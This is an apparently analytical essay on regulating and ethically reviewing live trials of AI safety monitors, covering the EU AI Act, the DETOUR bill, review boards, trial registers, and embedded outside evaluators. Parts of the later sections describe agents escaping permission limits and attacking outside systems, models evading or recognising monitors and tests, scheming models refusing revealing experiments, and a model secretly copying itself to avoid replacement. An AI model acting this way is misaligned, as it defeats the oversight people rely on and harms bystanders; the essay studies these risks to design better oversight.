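A general-purpose chatbot is not on the Act's high-risk list, so if its developer adds a monitor that checks replies and turns it on for 1% of users, Articles 60 and 61 do not require approval or consent. Data protection law still applies to the conversations. The Act also imposes separate duties concerning the risks of the most capable models, but none of its rules for those models gives users a right to refuse a trial.

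Small design differences can change whether a developer needs consent to test a monitor before release, even when the monitor's purpose stays the same. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's voice. A monitor that checks typed messages for distress falls outside that definition, but one that checks a user's voice for it is probably a high-risk system, so the developer would need consent.

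An employer that built its own hiring tool on the chatbot would become the provider of a high-risk system and would have to follow Article 60 when testing the tool before release. Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's developer would have to tell the employer about known limitations, unless the developer had clearly specified that others must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

| Trial in the EU | Do Articles 60 and 61 apply? |
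|---|---|
| Monitor tested with an unreleased hiring system | Yes |
| Monitor added to a hiring system already on the market | Only if the change creates a new system or the monitor is itself high-risk |
| Text monitor added to a general-purpose chatbot | No |
| Unreleased monitor that detects distress in a voice | Probably |
| Unreleased therapy chatbot that counts as a high-risk medical device | Yes, alongside medical device law |

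These rules would cover few of the trials described earlier if they were run in the EU today. The trials of the medical chatbots Therabot and AMIE are the most likely to be covered, and their researchers had already asked for consent. The rules would probably not cover the trials of TikTok's recommendation feed or OpenAI's routing of emotional messages.

### The DETOUR bill

Unlike the EU rules, which cover products awaiting release, the US Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction (DETOUR) bill would have covered experiments on existing users. Senators Mark Warner and Deb Fischer introduced it in 2019. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 and 2023, but Congress passed none of the versions.

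The 2019 version applied to online services with more than 100 million users in a 30-day period. It would have banned them from dividing users into groups for behavioural or psychological experiments without each user's informed consent, and accepting general terms of service would not have counted as consent. A company would have had to tell users and the public, at least every 90 days, about experiments meant to increase engagement or sales. It would also have needed an independent review board, registered with the Federal Trade Commission, with the power to reject behavioural research or require changes.

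These rules would probably have applied to TikTok's placebo button, because the company put users into groups and measured how long they stayed. They might also have applied to a trial of the chat monitor. Measuring whether people rephrase a blocked question or give up is a study of behaviour, but counting the replies the monitor flags may not be. A shadow deployment would have been the safest way for a company to avoid the consent rule, because every user gets the same product.

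The bill's main weakness was that it required consent only when a company divided users into groups. A company could have turned on an unproven monitor for everyone without triggering that rule, but would have needed consent to compare it with no monitor. The board might still have had to review the launch if the company treated it as research. The consent rule also treated a careful safety trial the same as an attempt to make users spend more.

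### Whether the rules discourage testing

Critics can argue that such rules delay protection. Suppose lawmakers extended Article 60 to the chatbot, which handles a million conversations a day, and harm occurred in one of every 100,000. If the monitor halved the harm, turning it on for everyone would prevent five harms a day, so a 30-day wait for approval would allow 150 harms that the monitor would have prevented. If the company had planned to begin with a trial on 1% of users, the same wait would allow only one or two. The argument is therefore strongest when a company already has good evidence and wants to protect everyone at once, but such a company also has the least need for a trial.

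Lawmakers could let providers make urgent fixes immediately if they notify the authority and run a comparison soon after the fix. The Act already contains a similar rule for high-risk systems on the market. Once the delayed requirements apply, a provider that finds its system does not comply will have to correct it immediately, without waiting for approval of a trial.

A stronger objection is that the rules favour releasing systems without real-world trials. For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider carries out the required assessment itself. It can then release the system for use on every applicant without asking an authority for approval or the applicants for consent, though employers will have to tell applicants that they are using it. A smaller trial before release requires both approval and consent. A company may therefore skip the trial to avoid the paperwork and rely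 on laboratory results instead.

Defenders of the Act can reasonably argue for more safeguards on an unfinished system, because an assessed one has had to meet requirements that the unfinished one has not. That difference is a less persuasive reason to demand nothing comparable when a provider exposes far more people to an assessed system whose effects it has never measured in real use.

The delay to the requirements makes this problem worse. A company that releases its hiring system before 2 December 2027 does not have to meet the requirements until it significantly changes the system's design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. If adding a monitor counts as a significant change, the company would have to bring the whole system up to standard just to add the monitor, and might leave it out. The Commission could reduce this risk by issuing guidance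 that a measure that only sends more decisions to a person is not, by itself, a significant change.

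## Proposals for review boards and trial registers

The EU's rules leave out most trials of safety measures on chatbots already in use. Researchers have proposed review boards, public registers and trial standards that could cover more of these trials. Nobody appears to have written a proposal specifically for live tests of alignment or oversight methods, and the closest is a single line in a table from 2019.

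### A review committee for AI research

In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2019), Jordan complained that many people had called for ethical review of AI research without saying who would sit on the board or what it could do. She based her design on the committees that review experiments in genetic engineering, which also began with great uncertainty about what could go wrong. Those committees sort experiments by risk. Researchers need only notify the committee of some experiments, while the riskiest need approval from both the committee and the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

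Jordan's version has four risk groups. The first includes games that adjust to the player, and the fourth includes systems that could escape human control with no known remedy. A local committee of at least seven people, including AI experts and someone from outside the institution, would review projects and pass the most worrying ones to a federal committee. As AI systems became more capable, the local committee would add a member to speak on their behalf.

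Jordan would send tests of failsafe or "kill switch" mechanisms in mature AI systems to the local committee and to the federal one for advice, and possibly to an ordinary ethics committee as well. She puts releasing a system without such mechanisms in her strictest category. This order is sensible because a company couldn't avoid review by leaving the safeguard out.

A chat monitor is harder to classify. It blocks replies but doesn't shut the assistant down, so a committee might not call it a failsafe. The trial could then count as a pilot study with human participants, which needs approval from both the local committee and an ethics committee. But that category describes volunteers in a controlled setting, and the monitor's users haven't volunteered and aren't in a controlled setting. Jordan wanted precise categories because vague ones lead to "vastly different review demands", but her categories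 don't settle which review this trial needs.

The main objection is bureaucracy. Jordan accepts that rigid procedures can slow researchers down and cost them money, that powerful interests can capture a board, and that the number of projects might overwhelm a single national commission. Her model for the federal committee was an NIH committee that had held public hearings on risky genetic experiments. In April 2019, six months before she published, NIH turned it into a forum with a broader focus.

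### Reviewing risk instead of research

Jordan's committee would review research, so a company could still try to avoid review by arguing that its 1% test was only product development. In *Governing AI-driven health research*, Friesen, Douglas-Jones, Marks and colleagues (2021) recommended that what a committee reviews should depend on risk and uncertainty, whether or not anyone calls it research.

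Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed* describes a case the present rule did not cover. An algorithm for identifying patients with complex health needs underestimated the needs of Black patients. No ethics committee oversaw it because hospitals used it to manage care, not for research. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* adds that attempts to reliably separate research from practice have been unsatisfactory, partly because routine quality improvement increasingly uses the same methods as research.

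Friesen and colleagues' rule for health research would also suit safety measures. Turning on an untested monitor for everyone involves at least as much uncertainty as a 1% trial and exposes 100 times as many people, so it would need at least as much review. A company that had already run a shadow deployment would know more about false alarms and might qualify for a lighter review.

Someone has to estimate a trial's risk before a committee sees it, and that person usually works for the developer. Engineers who are sure their monitor is harmless will report little uncertainty. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be fairly subtle, so it might honestly have reported a low risk. Regulators could add a trigger for review that doesn't depend on anyone's confidence, such as whether a new measure can block answers for more than 10,000 people.

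Friesen told Relias Media that regulators, not individual committees, would have to change what counts as reviewable. Her team also wanted committees to have clear authority over approval and to make decisions openly. Many of the boards technology companies were setting up were "advisory, internal, and hidden from public view". The Zurich experiment on Reddit later showed the risk of giving a committee only an advisory role.

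### Slow and inconsistent committees

Giving committees more work would also extend their existing problems to that work. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) drew on published research, workshops with 42 people from AI and data science institutions, and eight expert interviews. It found that committee members are often unpaid and may lack the time or training to review an AI project properly. When several institutions work on one study, their committees may review it by different standards, which can delay the research.

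Needing approval from every committee can delay a trial even if each committee is fairly quick. Suppose a trial involves ten hospitals, and each hospital's committee has a 90% chance of approving it within a month. If the committees decide independently, the chance that all ten approve it within the month is only 35%. One remedy is to let a single committee decide for all ten.

Workshops and interviews can identify such problems but can't measure how common they are. Some inconsistency comes from missing national rules. For example, *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* reports that the United States has no federal standard for using AI to develop research proposals, so institutions must set their own limits.

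Slow review is particularly awkward for AI because the product changes often. If a committee takes three months to approve a trial and the company updates its model every month, the approved trial will test a system that users no longer have. The committee could approve a range of model changes in advance and review only changes outside that range.

Committees also approve work that they arguably should have stopped. The Ada Lovelace Institute points to image-recognition projects that claimed to identify gay people or criminals and had passed institutional review. It attributes the problem partly to committees focusing narrowly on research methods and reviewing a project only once, before it starts. For high-risk work, it recommends review at several stages. A committee could review the chat monitor before the shadow deployment and again before the monitor blocked anyone.

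The institute also criticised company committees for keeping their decisions secret and binding outside experts with strict confidentiality agreements. But review can improve a study. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) found that 58% of researchers who dealt with Stanford's separate review of social risks felt it had influenced their project's design.

### A public register

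A register would let outsiders see a trial even if the company's own committee worked in secret. In *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI*, Hill proposes an "AI ClinicalTrials.gov", named after the US register of medical trials. Before releasing a new AI product or a major update, an organisation would have to register it and assess its psychological, ethical and social effects. The assessment could use simulations, small pilots or longer studies. A high-risk system would also have to meet safety and trust thresholds set beforehand.

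Hill argues that current oversight is fragmented, usually comes after the harm and concentrates on technical compliance, so his proposal mainly concerns how AI products affect people. A safety measure would enter the register only if it was a new product or a major update, but small changes can matter too. For example, OpenAI might not have registered the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Hill also doesn't say in his one-page outline who would set the thresholds or check the assessments.

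A register could be more useful for safety trials if it recorded experiments as well as products. With such a register, TikTok would have had to state publicly that about 15 million people would go without a protection, and for how long, and someone might have objected before the experiment began.

Companies could object that registration would reveal trade secrets. Jordan, who also wanted a public database of AI projects, answered that drug companies register their trials and still protect their proprietary information. A detailed entry on a safety filter could also help people evade it. The register could publish a trial's size, length and main outcomes immediately but keep the filter's triggers sealed. The EU goes much further and hides most entries in its database for tests of high-risk systems from the public.

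### Trial phases and permission to train

Medicine also controls new treatments by testing them in phases. Three of a drug's four trial phases typically take place before approval, and a single phase can last from a few months to four years, according to *Certified Safe* (2024).

A hospital could phase in an AI tool in a similar way. It would first run the tool silently on current patients' records, then let a few doctors use it under close supervision, and then compare wards with and without it. After general release, the hospital would keep checking for errors. This process resembles a software team's staged rollout, except that the hospital would need evidence from one phase before starting the next. The process would work for a diagnostic tool or for a monitor that checks one, but an update halfway through could make the earlier evidence irrelevant, and the hospital would then have to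 decide which phases to repeat.

*Certified Safe* applies prior approval to the most capable AI models. A developer seeking approval would forecast how capable its model would become, and outside monitors would compare the model's progress during training with the forecast. A board could pause training if, a third of the way through, the model was already among the best in the world and seemed likely to improve substantially. It could also pause training if new forecasts would probably have led it to refuse approval.

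This proposal is about how powerful a model is, not whether a safeguard works, so it would rarely apply to a monitor added to a finished chatbot. Its main weakness is that it depends on forecasts. If they are too high, dangerous progress may look normal, and if they are too low, the board may pause harmless work. However, it lets someone outside the company stop work before anyone is hurt. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, the company itself judged when it had enough evidence to continue.

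### Guidelines for randomised trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) gives the most detailed advice on running trials. Its 33 guidelines cover experiments that randomly give some people access to AI and measure the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. A trial of a monitor instead gives everyone the same assistant and varies the safeguard.

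The guidelines argued that older standards did not fit such studies. Medical standards mostly assume that a treatment stays the same throughout a trial, but AI models change. These standards also barely address people in the control group who use AI on their own. Another recent standard for reporting AI tests excludes randomised trials.

Much of the advice would still help a company test a monitor. The company should keep both groups on the same model version, since updating only one would spoil the comparison. It should also choose an outcome that reflects what it cares about. A count of blocked replies would be a poor measure of safety, because a monitor can raise it by blocking harmless ones.

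*Reality Check* (2025) calls field testing "relatively nascent" in AI evaluation. It recommends observing users in several sessions over days or weeks, which would show whether they learn to rephrase blocked requests. It also recommends balancing natural conditions against participants' safety.

One of the guidelines' statistical standards would have an ethical cost in a safety trial. For new causal claims, they lower the conventional 5% significance level to 0.5%. For the monitor that halves a harm of 1 in 100,000 conversations, this raises the number needed from about 4.7 million per group to 8 million:

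*n* = (2.81 + 0.84)² × (0.00001 + 0.000005) / (0.00001 − 0.000005)² ≈ 8 million

The stricter standard raises avoidable harms in the control group from about 24 to about 40. That makes sense for a published claim that other developers will rely on, but a company deciding whether to keep a cheap monitor may reasonably accept weaker evidence to avoid about 16 more harms.

The five principles behind the guidelines cover valid measurement, cause and effect, wider applicability, sound statistics and openness. All five are about whether others can trust the result, so a trial could meet them and still mistreat its participants. For example, TikTok's fake reset button was a good experimental control, but it was dishonest to users.

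### The AI system as the research subject

All these proposals aim to protect people, but the essay *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like* considers protecting the AI system and gives two reasons for doing so.

One concern is the welfare of the AI system itself. If things can go well or badly for it, deceiving it, manipulating its internal states or placing it in distressing situations might harm it. The author thinks current models probably don't have morally important interests, but would like developers to work out a policy before the question becomes urgent.

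The other reason is to protect future deals with models. A capable model whose goals conflict with its developer's might agree to help people in return for some benefit instead of trying to seize power, but only if it believed the offer. If researchers had often made fake offers in experiments, the model might reasonably suspect another test. The author expects a review policy to do more for welfare than for deals, since experiments are only one influence on whether a model trusts people.

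The author considers letting AI systems refuse experiments that could be very bad for them, but rejects a blanket right to refuse. Frequent refusals could seriously slow safety research, and a model that was hiding its goals would have the most reason to refuse the experiments most likely to expose them. Asking the model to explain its refusal might not help, because it could say that the experiment would feel terrible, and nobody could check whether that was true.

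The essay suggests four compromises:

- **A refusal budget.** A model may refuse a small share of experiments, such as 1%. In 1,000 experiments it could refuse ten. This works best if a few experiments cause most of the harm to the model but the useful safety results are spread over many. If only five experiments could reveal hidden goals, a scheming model could refuse all five.
- **All or nothing.** A model either accepts all experiments or refuses them all and probably isn't released. The author compares this to a job that requires a background check, but a person who declines can apply elsewhere.
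- **A refusal threshold.** Researchers ask many copies of the model, and if more than a set share refuse, every copy may opt out. Scheming copies might coordinate their answers.
- **Sampling.** Researchers keep asking copies until enough agree, and use only those. If 10% agree, 1,000 interviews produce about 100 willing copies. The author is unsure whether this is ethical. The willing copies may also behave differently from the rest, just as human volunteers do.

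The author doesn't support a general ban on deceiving AI systems either, because tests could become much less informative if models knew they were being tested. Researchers could instead make narrower promises, such as never offering a deal that they don't intend to honour. The author suggests they could also promise not to deceive models about whether they are acting in the real world, such as whether they have internet access. Anthropic accidentally broke such a rule in the hacking tests that reached three outside organisations.

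Another possible rule would let researchers leave a model uncertain but forbid them to make it confident of something false. Researchers could also debrief a model by telling it that the bad events in a scenario weren't real. This would take little effort but might not achieve much if the conversation ended immediately afterwards.

The essay supports monitoring most strongly. Simple programs could check a model's words and internal activity for signs of distress or a wish to leave, and alert staff, who would decide whether to pause the experiment. The author wants someone outside the experimental team to be responsible for this, because the team has an incentive to keep going. Developers might also record what they did to each model so they could compensate it later.

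A related proposal, *Seeking feedback and collaborators for an AI welfare project*, would have a panel of different AI models review safety evaluations for welfare concerns. However, models trained on similar text might share blind spots.

An obvious objection is that these proposals might slow safety research to protect models that can't be harmed. The author shares this worry and would be content with a voluntary company policy. The essay covers only experiments on a model's behaviour or internal workings, not ordinary training or deployment, so its proposals would apply only partly to a live trial.

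### A monitor for 1% of users

If the company from the earlier example wanted to try its new monitor on 1% of its users, the proposals would treat the trial very differently.

| Proposal | Who would review it | What would be recorded | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's committees | A local AI committee, perhaps with an ethics committee and a federal one | An entry in a public project database | The committee refuses approval |
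| Friesen and colleagues' risk rule | An ethics committee, if the risk and uncertainty are high enough | The committee's decision | The committee refuses approval |
| Hill's register | Not specified | Expected effects on people and society, if the monitor is a major update | A high-risk system misses a preset threshold |
| *Certified Safe* | Probably nobody, because the model is already trained | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
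| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | No required reviewer | Methods, model version and changes to the plan | No outside authority |
| *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like* | Company staff, consultants or a regulator | Evidence of the AI's consent | Staff respond to signs of distress in the AI |

The committees could prevent a trial from starting, but most of these proposals include little about stopping one that has already begun. The essay on AI subjects covers this most directly, though the monitoring it proposes protects the assistant rather than the users.

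The company could combine the useful parts by running a shadow deployment, then taking the results to a committee that included outsiders and could refuse the trial. The committee would check the false alarm rate, the help available to wrongly blocked users and the wording of the notice. As the Zurich case showed, the committee would also need to approve any important change to the plan.

The public entry would list the trial's size and length (1% of users for 30 days), the versions of the assistant and the monitor, and the main outcomes, such as the share of dangerous replies that the monitor catches and the share of harmless conversations that it interrupts. The triggers would stay sealed. The company would have to publish the results even if the monitor failed.

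The entry would also include a stopping rule. With 10,000 conversations a day in the trial, the monitor should wrongly block about 100, few enough for staff to read every blocked conversation. If the errors are independent, the daily number of wrongful blocks will usually stay between 80 and 120. The company could promise to switch the monitor off if there were more than 150 wrongful blocks on any day, or if a wrongly blocked user came to serious harm. It would need the committee's permission to restart.

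The company could also easily be honest with the assistant by telling it, in both groups, that a monitor may be checking the conversation. This would be true, because each conversation has a chance of being in the monitored group. The comparison would stay fair, as it would with a notice to all users.

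## Safeguards that have no clear counterpart

The plan for the 1% trial would work mainly because the company knows who its users are and can switch the monitor off. Other safeguards in research ethics are harder to apply to AI trials because they assume that investigators can ask the people at risk for consent, that one mistake harms a limited number of people, that a small test resembles a large one, and that someone other than the investigator can end the trial. AI agents can reach strangers and may notice that they are being tested, which weakens all of these assumptions.

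### Consent when strangers are at risk

Someone who joins a vaccine trial can consent to a risk of infection for herself, but not for the people she lives with. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* explains that US rules set no specific limit on the risks researchers may impose on nonparticipants, and do not require nonparticipants' consent. The article cites Holly Fernandez Lynch, who finds this hard to reconcile with the idea that participants and bystanders matter equally.

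Ethics committees partly fill the gap. SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) recommends that committees identify and reduce risks to people outside a study when those risks are greater than minimal. They should consider how likely and serious the harm is, whether investigators could foresee it, and how directly it follows from the research. *Why IRBs should protect bystanders in human research* (2020) also favours a role for committees, though in some cases they might only confirm that another body, such as a drug regulator, has dealt with the risk.

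An agent that breaks into a company's systems during a test causes serious and direct harm, so the main question is whether the testers could have foreseen it. Testers could perhaps have claimed surprise before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. That excuse was much weaker when AISI's agents began approaching strangers a few days later.

A committee still decides for bystanders without asking them. The closest precedent for research on people whom nobody can ask is emergency medicine. An ambulance crew testing a drug for cardiac arrest can't get consent from an unconscious patient. Under eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, section 50.24 of the Food and Drug Administration's rules, a committee may approve such a trial only if:

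- the patients' lives are in danger and existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory;
- the patients could benefit directly;
- consent is not feasible, partly because investigators can't reasonably identify likely patients beforehand;
- the trial could not practicably go ahead otherwise.

The investigators must also consult representatives of the communities the patients will come from, and publish the plan and its risks beforehand and the results afterwards. They must tell each patient or a relative about the trial as soon as feasible, and explain that the patient can leave it.

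Bystanders to an agent trial fit one of the emergency rule's conditions well, because nobody can list in advance the people a runaway agent will reach. But they were not in danger before the trial and gain nothing directly from it, so the rule does not justify exposing them.

Its protections are still worth copying. The relevant community would be the people who run websites, software libraries and hosting services. The company could consult some of them, publish the test dates and the network addresses it will use, and keep a phone line open day and night. Hugging Face might then have learned sooner who was attacking it. The list of addresses would not always help, because OpenAI's agents also worked through other people's accounts.

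FDA kept the consultation and disclosure requirements in its 1996 emergency rule, although some commenters concluded that nobody could meet them. A company might similarly object that it can't consult the whole internet. According to FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent*, the requirements drew more comments than any other part of the proposal, and most of those comments supported them. FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011), as updated in 2013, makes clear that the agency has no power under the rule to waive them.

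Consultation and notice are probably enough when the worst likely outcome for an outsider is a nuisance, such as an unwanted entry in a contest. If an agent might steal passwords or damage someone's systems, the company also has to keep its agents away from outsiders, and should not run the trial if it can't.

### A limit on the damage

A drug trial with 20 volunteers mostly endangers those 20 people. *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks* (Segal and Wendler, 2024) points out that regulations around the world set no limit on the risks that consenting adults may accept, although most committees refuse some risks as too high. Much of the limit on total harm therefore comes from the number of participants.

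The number of sessions in an agent trial doesn't limit how many outside systems the trial can harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, a single agent's malicious package ran on 15 of them. Some harm also continues after the trial, because the company can't take back a dangerous file that strangers have already copied.

The Common Rule tells committees to disregard the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. SACHRP reads this exclusion narrowly. In its example of a study of aggression among the younger brothers of teenage offenders, the committee should consider whether the study will stigmatise the families, but not whether politicians might later use the results to justify putting such families under surveillance. By the same reasoning, a committee could consider any damage an agent does to outsiders during a trial. It would have to ignore what companies and governments do with a successful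 technique afterwards.

A trial of a safety technique can have important later effects. Some participants in HIV prevention trials overestimate how well the treatment protects them and take more sexual risks, which endangers their partners. Similarly, if a monitor does well in a trial, a company may overestimate how well it protects against harm and release a more dangerous model or give the model more access, and the total risk may rise.

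Stanford's Ethics and Society Review addresses this kind of effect. Researchers describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel responds. They can't receive their grant until they have completed this process. In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals, and its most common concerns included harm to minority groups and dual use, meaning that someone could use the research to cause harm. Rahimzadeh and colleagues suggest that investigators testing AI in medical trials make a similar assessment, which would also identify the groups most likely to be harmed.

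A company could make computing power conditional on the review, as Stanford does with funding. The review would make long-range harms harder to ignore, but it relies on people imagining them and does not limit their size.

The company can limit its possible losses through the agents' permissions. If it runs 50 agents, gives each an account that can spend at most $100, and lets none of them publish anything or contact anyone, the most they can spend is $5,000, however badly they behave. An estimate of average loss does not set such a limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $10 billion is an average loss of $10, but the company could not repay the $10 billion if that loss occurred.

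This limit works only while the agents can't get around it, and the agents in OpenAI's tests got around theirs. Someone outside the project should therefore check what would happen if any one barrier failed. SACHRP notes that institutions working with hazardous biological agents already have separate biosafety committees, whose job includes protecting public health and the environment. A similar committee of security experts could review agent trials. Its approval would provide good assurance about an agent that can only suggest refunds, but much less about one skilled at breaking out of restricted systems.

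### Starting small

Drug developers usually test a new compound on animals and then give small doses to a few volunteers. Even the emergency rule requires animal and other preclinical studies. Starting with small doses works because a larger dose often produces more of the same effect. An AI safety team could start small by using a weaker model, a simpler task or fewer agents, but any of these can remove the failure it needs to study.

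Suppose a monitor catches 99% of a small model's attempts to conceal what it is doing, because the model is bad at concealment. This is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a stronger model that can edit its records. If the small model never tries to conceal anything, the monitor will have nothing to catch.

Tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do can mislead about how an agent would act. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise such tests in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. In their example, a model is told that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent at work would have to infer the planned replacement from emails, messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and it would have real tools for making the copy. They argue that the agent may behave differently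 because its inputs, available actions, interactions and internal processing all differ from those of the model in the test. They call their evidence preliminary and accept that whether the behaviour does differ is still unknown.

Researchers interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) had similar doubts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it was very difficult to ensure that results are very informative beyond the settings in which researchers tested the model. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said tests become less accurate as systems grow more complex, particularly when several agents work together.

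The number of agents matters because they can influence each other. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while 1,200, roughly the number that exchanged messages in OpenAI's test, can form 719,400. A pilot with ten agents could not have shown hundreds joining an attack, though it might have shown two of them sharing a file.

A better way to start small is to use the strongest model and restrict what it can do. The team might begin in a sealed copy of the workplace, then let the agent read real files, then let it take actions that staff can easily reverse. At each step, the company can run far more sessions than a drug trial could enroll patients. Trials to find a safe drug dose often begin with three patients at each level, and a side effect that affects one patient in ten has a 73% chance of appearing in none of them. Three hundred independent sessions would almost certainly reveal a failure that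 common.

The team can also tell the model to try to evade the monitor, instead of waiting for it to do so. This is a hard test for the monitor, although a model told to cheat may cheat differently from one that does so unprompted.

These methods may be better than medicine's for finding failures that somebody has already thought of. They do much less to reveal failures that appear only at full scale or on the open internet, and a new version of the model may fail in ways the old one didn't.

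### Equipoise without a standard treatment

AI developers have no agreed standard of care to compare a new safety technique with, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Doctors who disagree about a new treatment can compare it with the usual care, and they usually agree about how dangerous the disease is.

In a hypothetical example, a company is considering a monitor for its coding agents. In a million sessions the monitor would wrongly interrupt 10,000, at a cost of $1 each. It would also prevent half of all serious incidents, which cost $10,000 each. Two experts accept all these figures but disagree about how often serious incidents occur.

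| In a million sessions | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents without the monitor | 10 | 0.1 |
| Incidents prevented | 5 | 0.05 |
| Savings from preventing them | $50,000 | $500 |
| Cost of wrongful interruptions | $10,000 | $10,000 |

One expert thinks it is reckless to leave anyone without the monitor, and another thinks the monitor is a waste of money. Both are certain, but the profession is divided, and medical ethicists often accept that division as equipoise.

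The trial might not settle their disagreement, since both experts could reasonably keep their original views after seeing the results. With a million sessions in each group, it would measure the interruptions very precisely. But if the first expert is right, it would record about ten incidents without the monitor and five with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the second is right, it would probably record none.

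More information doesn't always help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The evaluators saw a great deal of confidential evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain.

One substitute is to agree on minimum protection for both groups and test only what the new measure adds. In the example, every agent would have limited access, and staff would be able to shut it down. Before the trial, each expert would also write down what result would change their mind. If no plausible result would, the company would have little reason to expose anyone to the trial. The experts should include outsiders, because a company can reach agreement by hiring people who think alike.

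This is good enough for harms that the company can repair, but not if a credible minority of experts believes that one version could cause a catastrophe. In medicine, a trial can go ahead when experts disagree partly because the worst outcome would harm people who agreed to take part. Here it would also harm everyone else, so the company should compare the versions in a sealed test until the minority's concern has been answered.

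### Blinding a system that may notice

Doctors often run trials in which neither they nor the patients know who is receiving the treatment, so that their expectations can't affect the results. A company can likewise keep users and analysts unaware of which users have a monitor. It has less control over evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested and can behave unusually well as a result.

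Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one random test transcript and one random real one, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a simple human baseline and 50% for guessing. Both people and models recognised tests more easily when they involved agents rather than chat. Newer models may well be better at recognising tests.

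A model may recognise a test without behaving differently, but even a small change in behaviour can badly distort the result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of sessions it thinks are real and 0.1% of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 0.28%, less than a third of the true rate.

Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from production traffic, as OpenAI has done. In one version, researchers take a stored conversation, remove the assistant's last reply and have the new model write a replacement. The user's messages are real, so they contain few of the clues that give away an invented scenario. Researchers can repeat this with thousands of conversations before exposing any user to the new model.

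Replaying past conversations with a new model, like any offline test, can't show how users would react, and users wrote the earlier messages in response to an older model. Testing an agent also requires files and websites that respond to its actions, and a simulated website may look fake to the agent. Because the conversations are private, the company should remove identifying details and respect users' choices about how it may use their data.

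A live trial avoids most of these problems because the sessions are real, but the model may still notice signs of the monitor. Suppose it does so in half of its sessions and behaves better in those. At the same rates as before, misbehaviour would fall from 1% to 0.55% even if the monitor never caught anything. This would be a benefit if the company kept the monitor running everywhere, much as a visible camera can deter theft, but relying on the result would be dangerous if the model later worked somewhere without the monitor.

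The team can reduce the difference between the groups by giving the model the same information in both and hiding the monitor until it acts. It can also compare the model's behaviour in sessions where its written reasoning mentions a possible test with its behaviour in the rest, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down. A model can also mistake a real setting for a test, as when one of Anthropic's models persuaded itself that the real internet was a simulation.

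Real traffic and identical notices are probably a workable substitute for blinding in ordinary chat. They are not yet enough for agents, because realistic agent tests are much harder to build and nobody can confirm that the model did not recognize them as tests.

### Someone outside who can stop it

The emergency rule goes further than most by requiring an independent committee to monitor the data. The closest equivalent in AI is the embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside a company with employee-like access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly did the same.

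Earlier evaluators had much less freedom. METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about tests of the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers need approval to publish.

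In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and explain which kinds of evidence were missing, but readers can't judge for themselves whether the conclusions follow from the evidence.

Medical monitoring boards also keep their data secret, usually until the trial ends, but their secrecy is easier to accept because they can act on the data. An evaluator that can only publish its findings needs to persuade the public, and redactions make that harder.

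OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, differ for each:

- **Apollo** will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report a refusal to confirm.
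- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than METR had proposed.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models that are only for internal use.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

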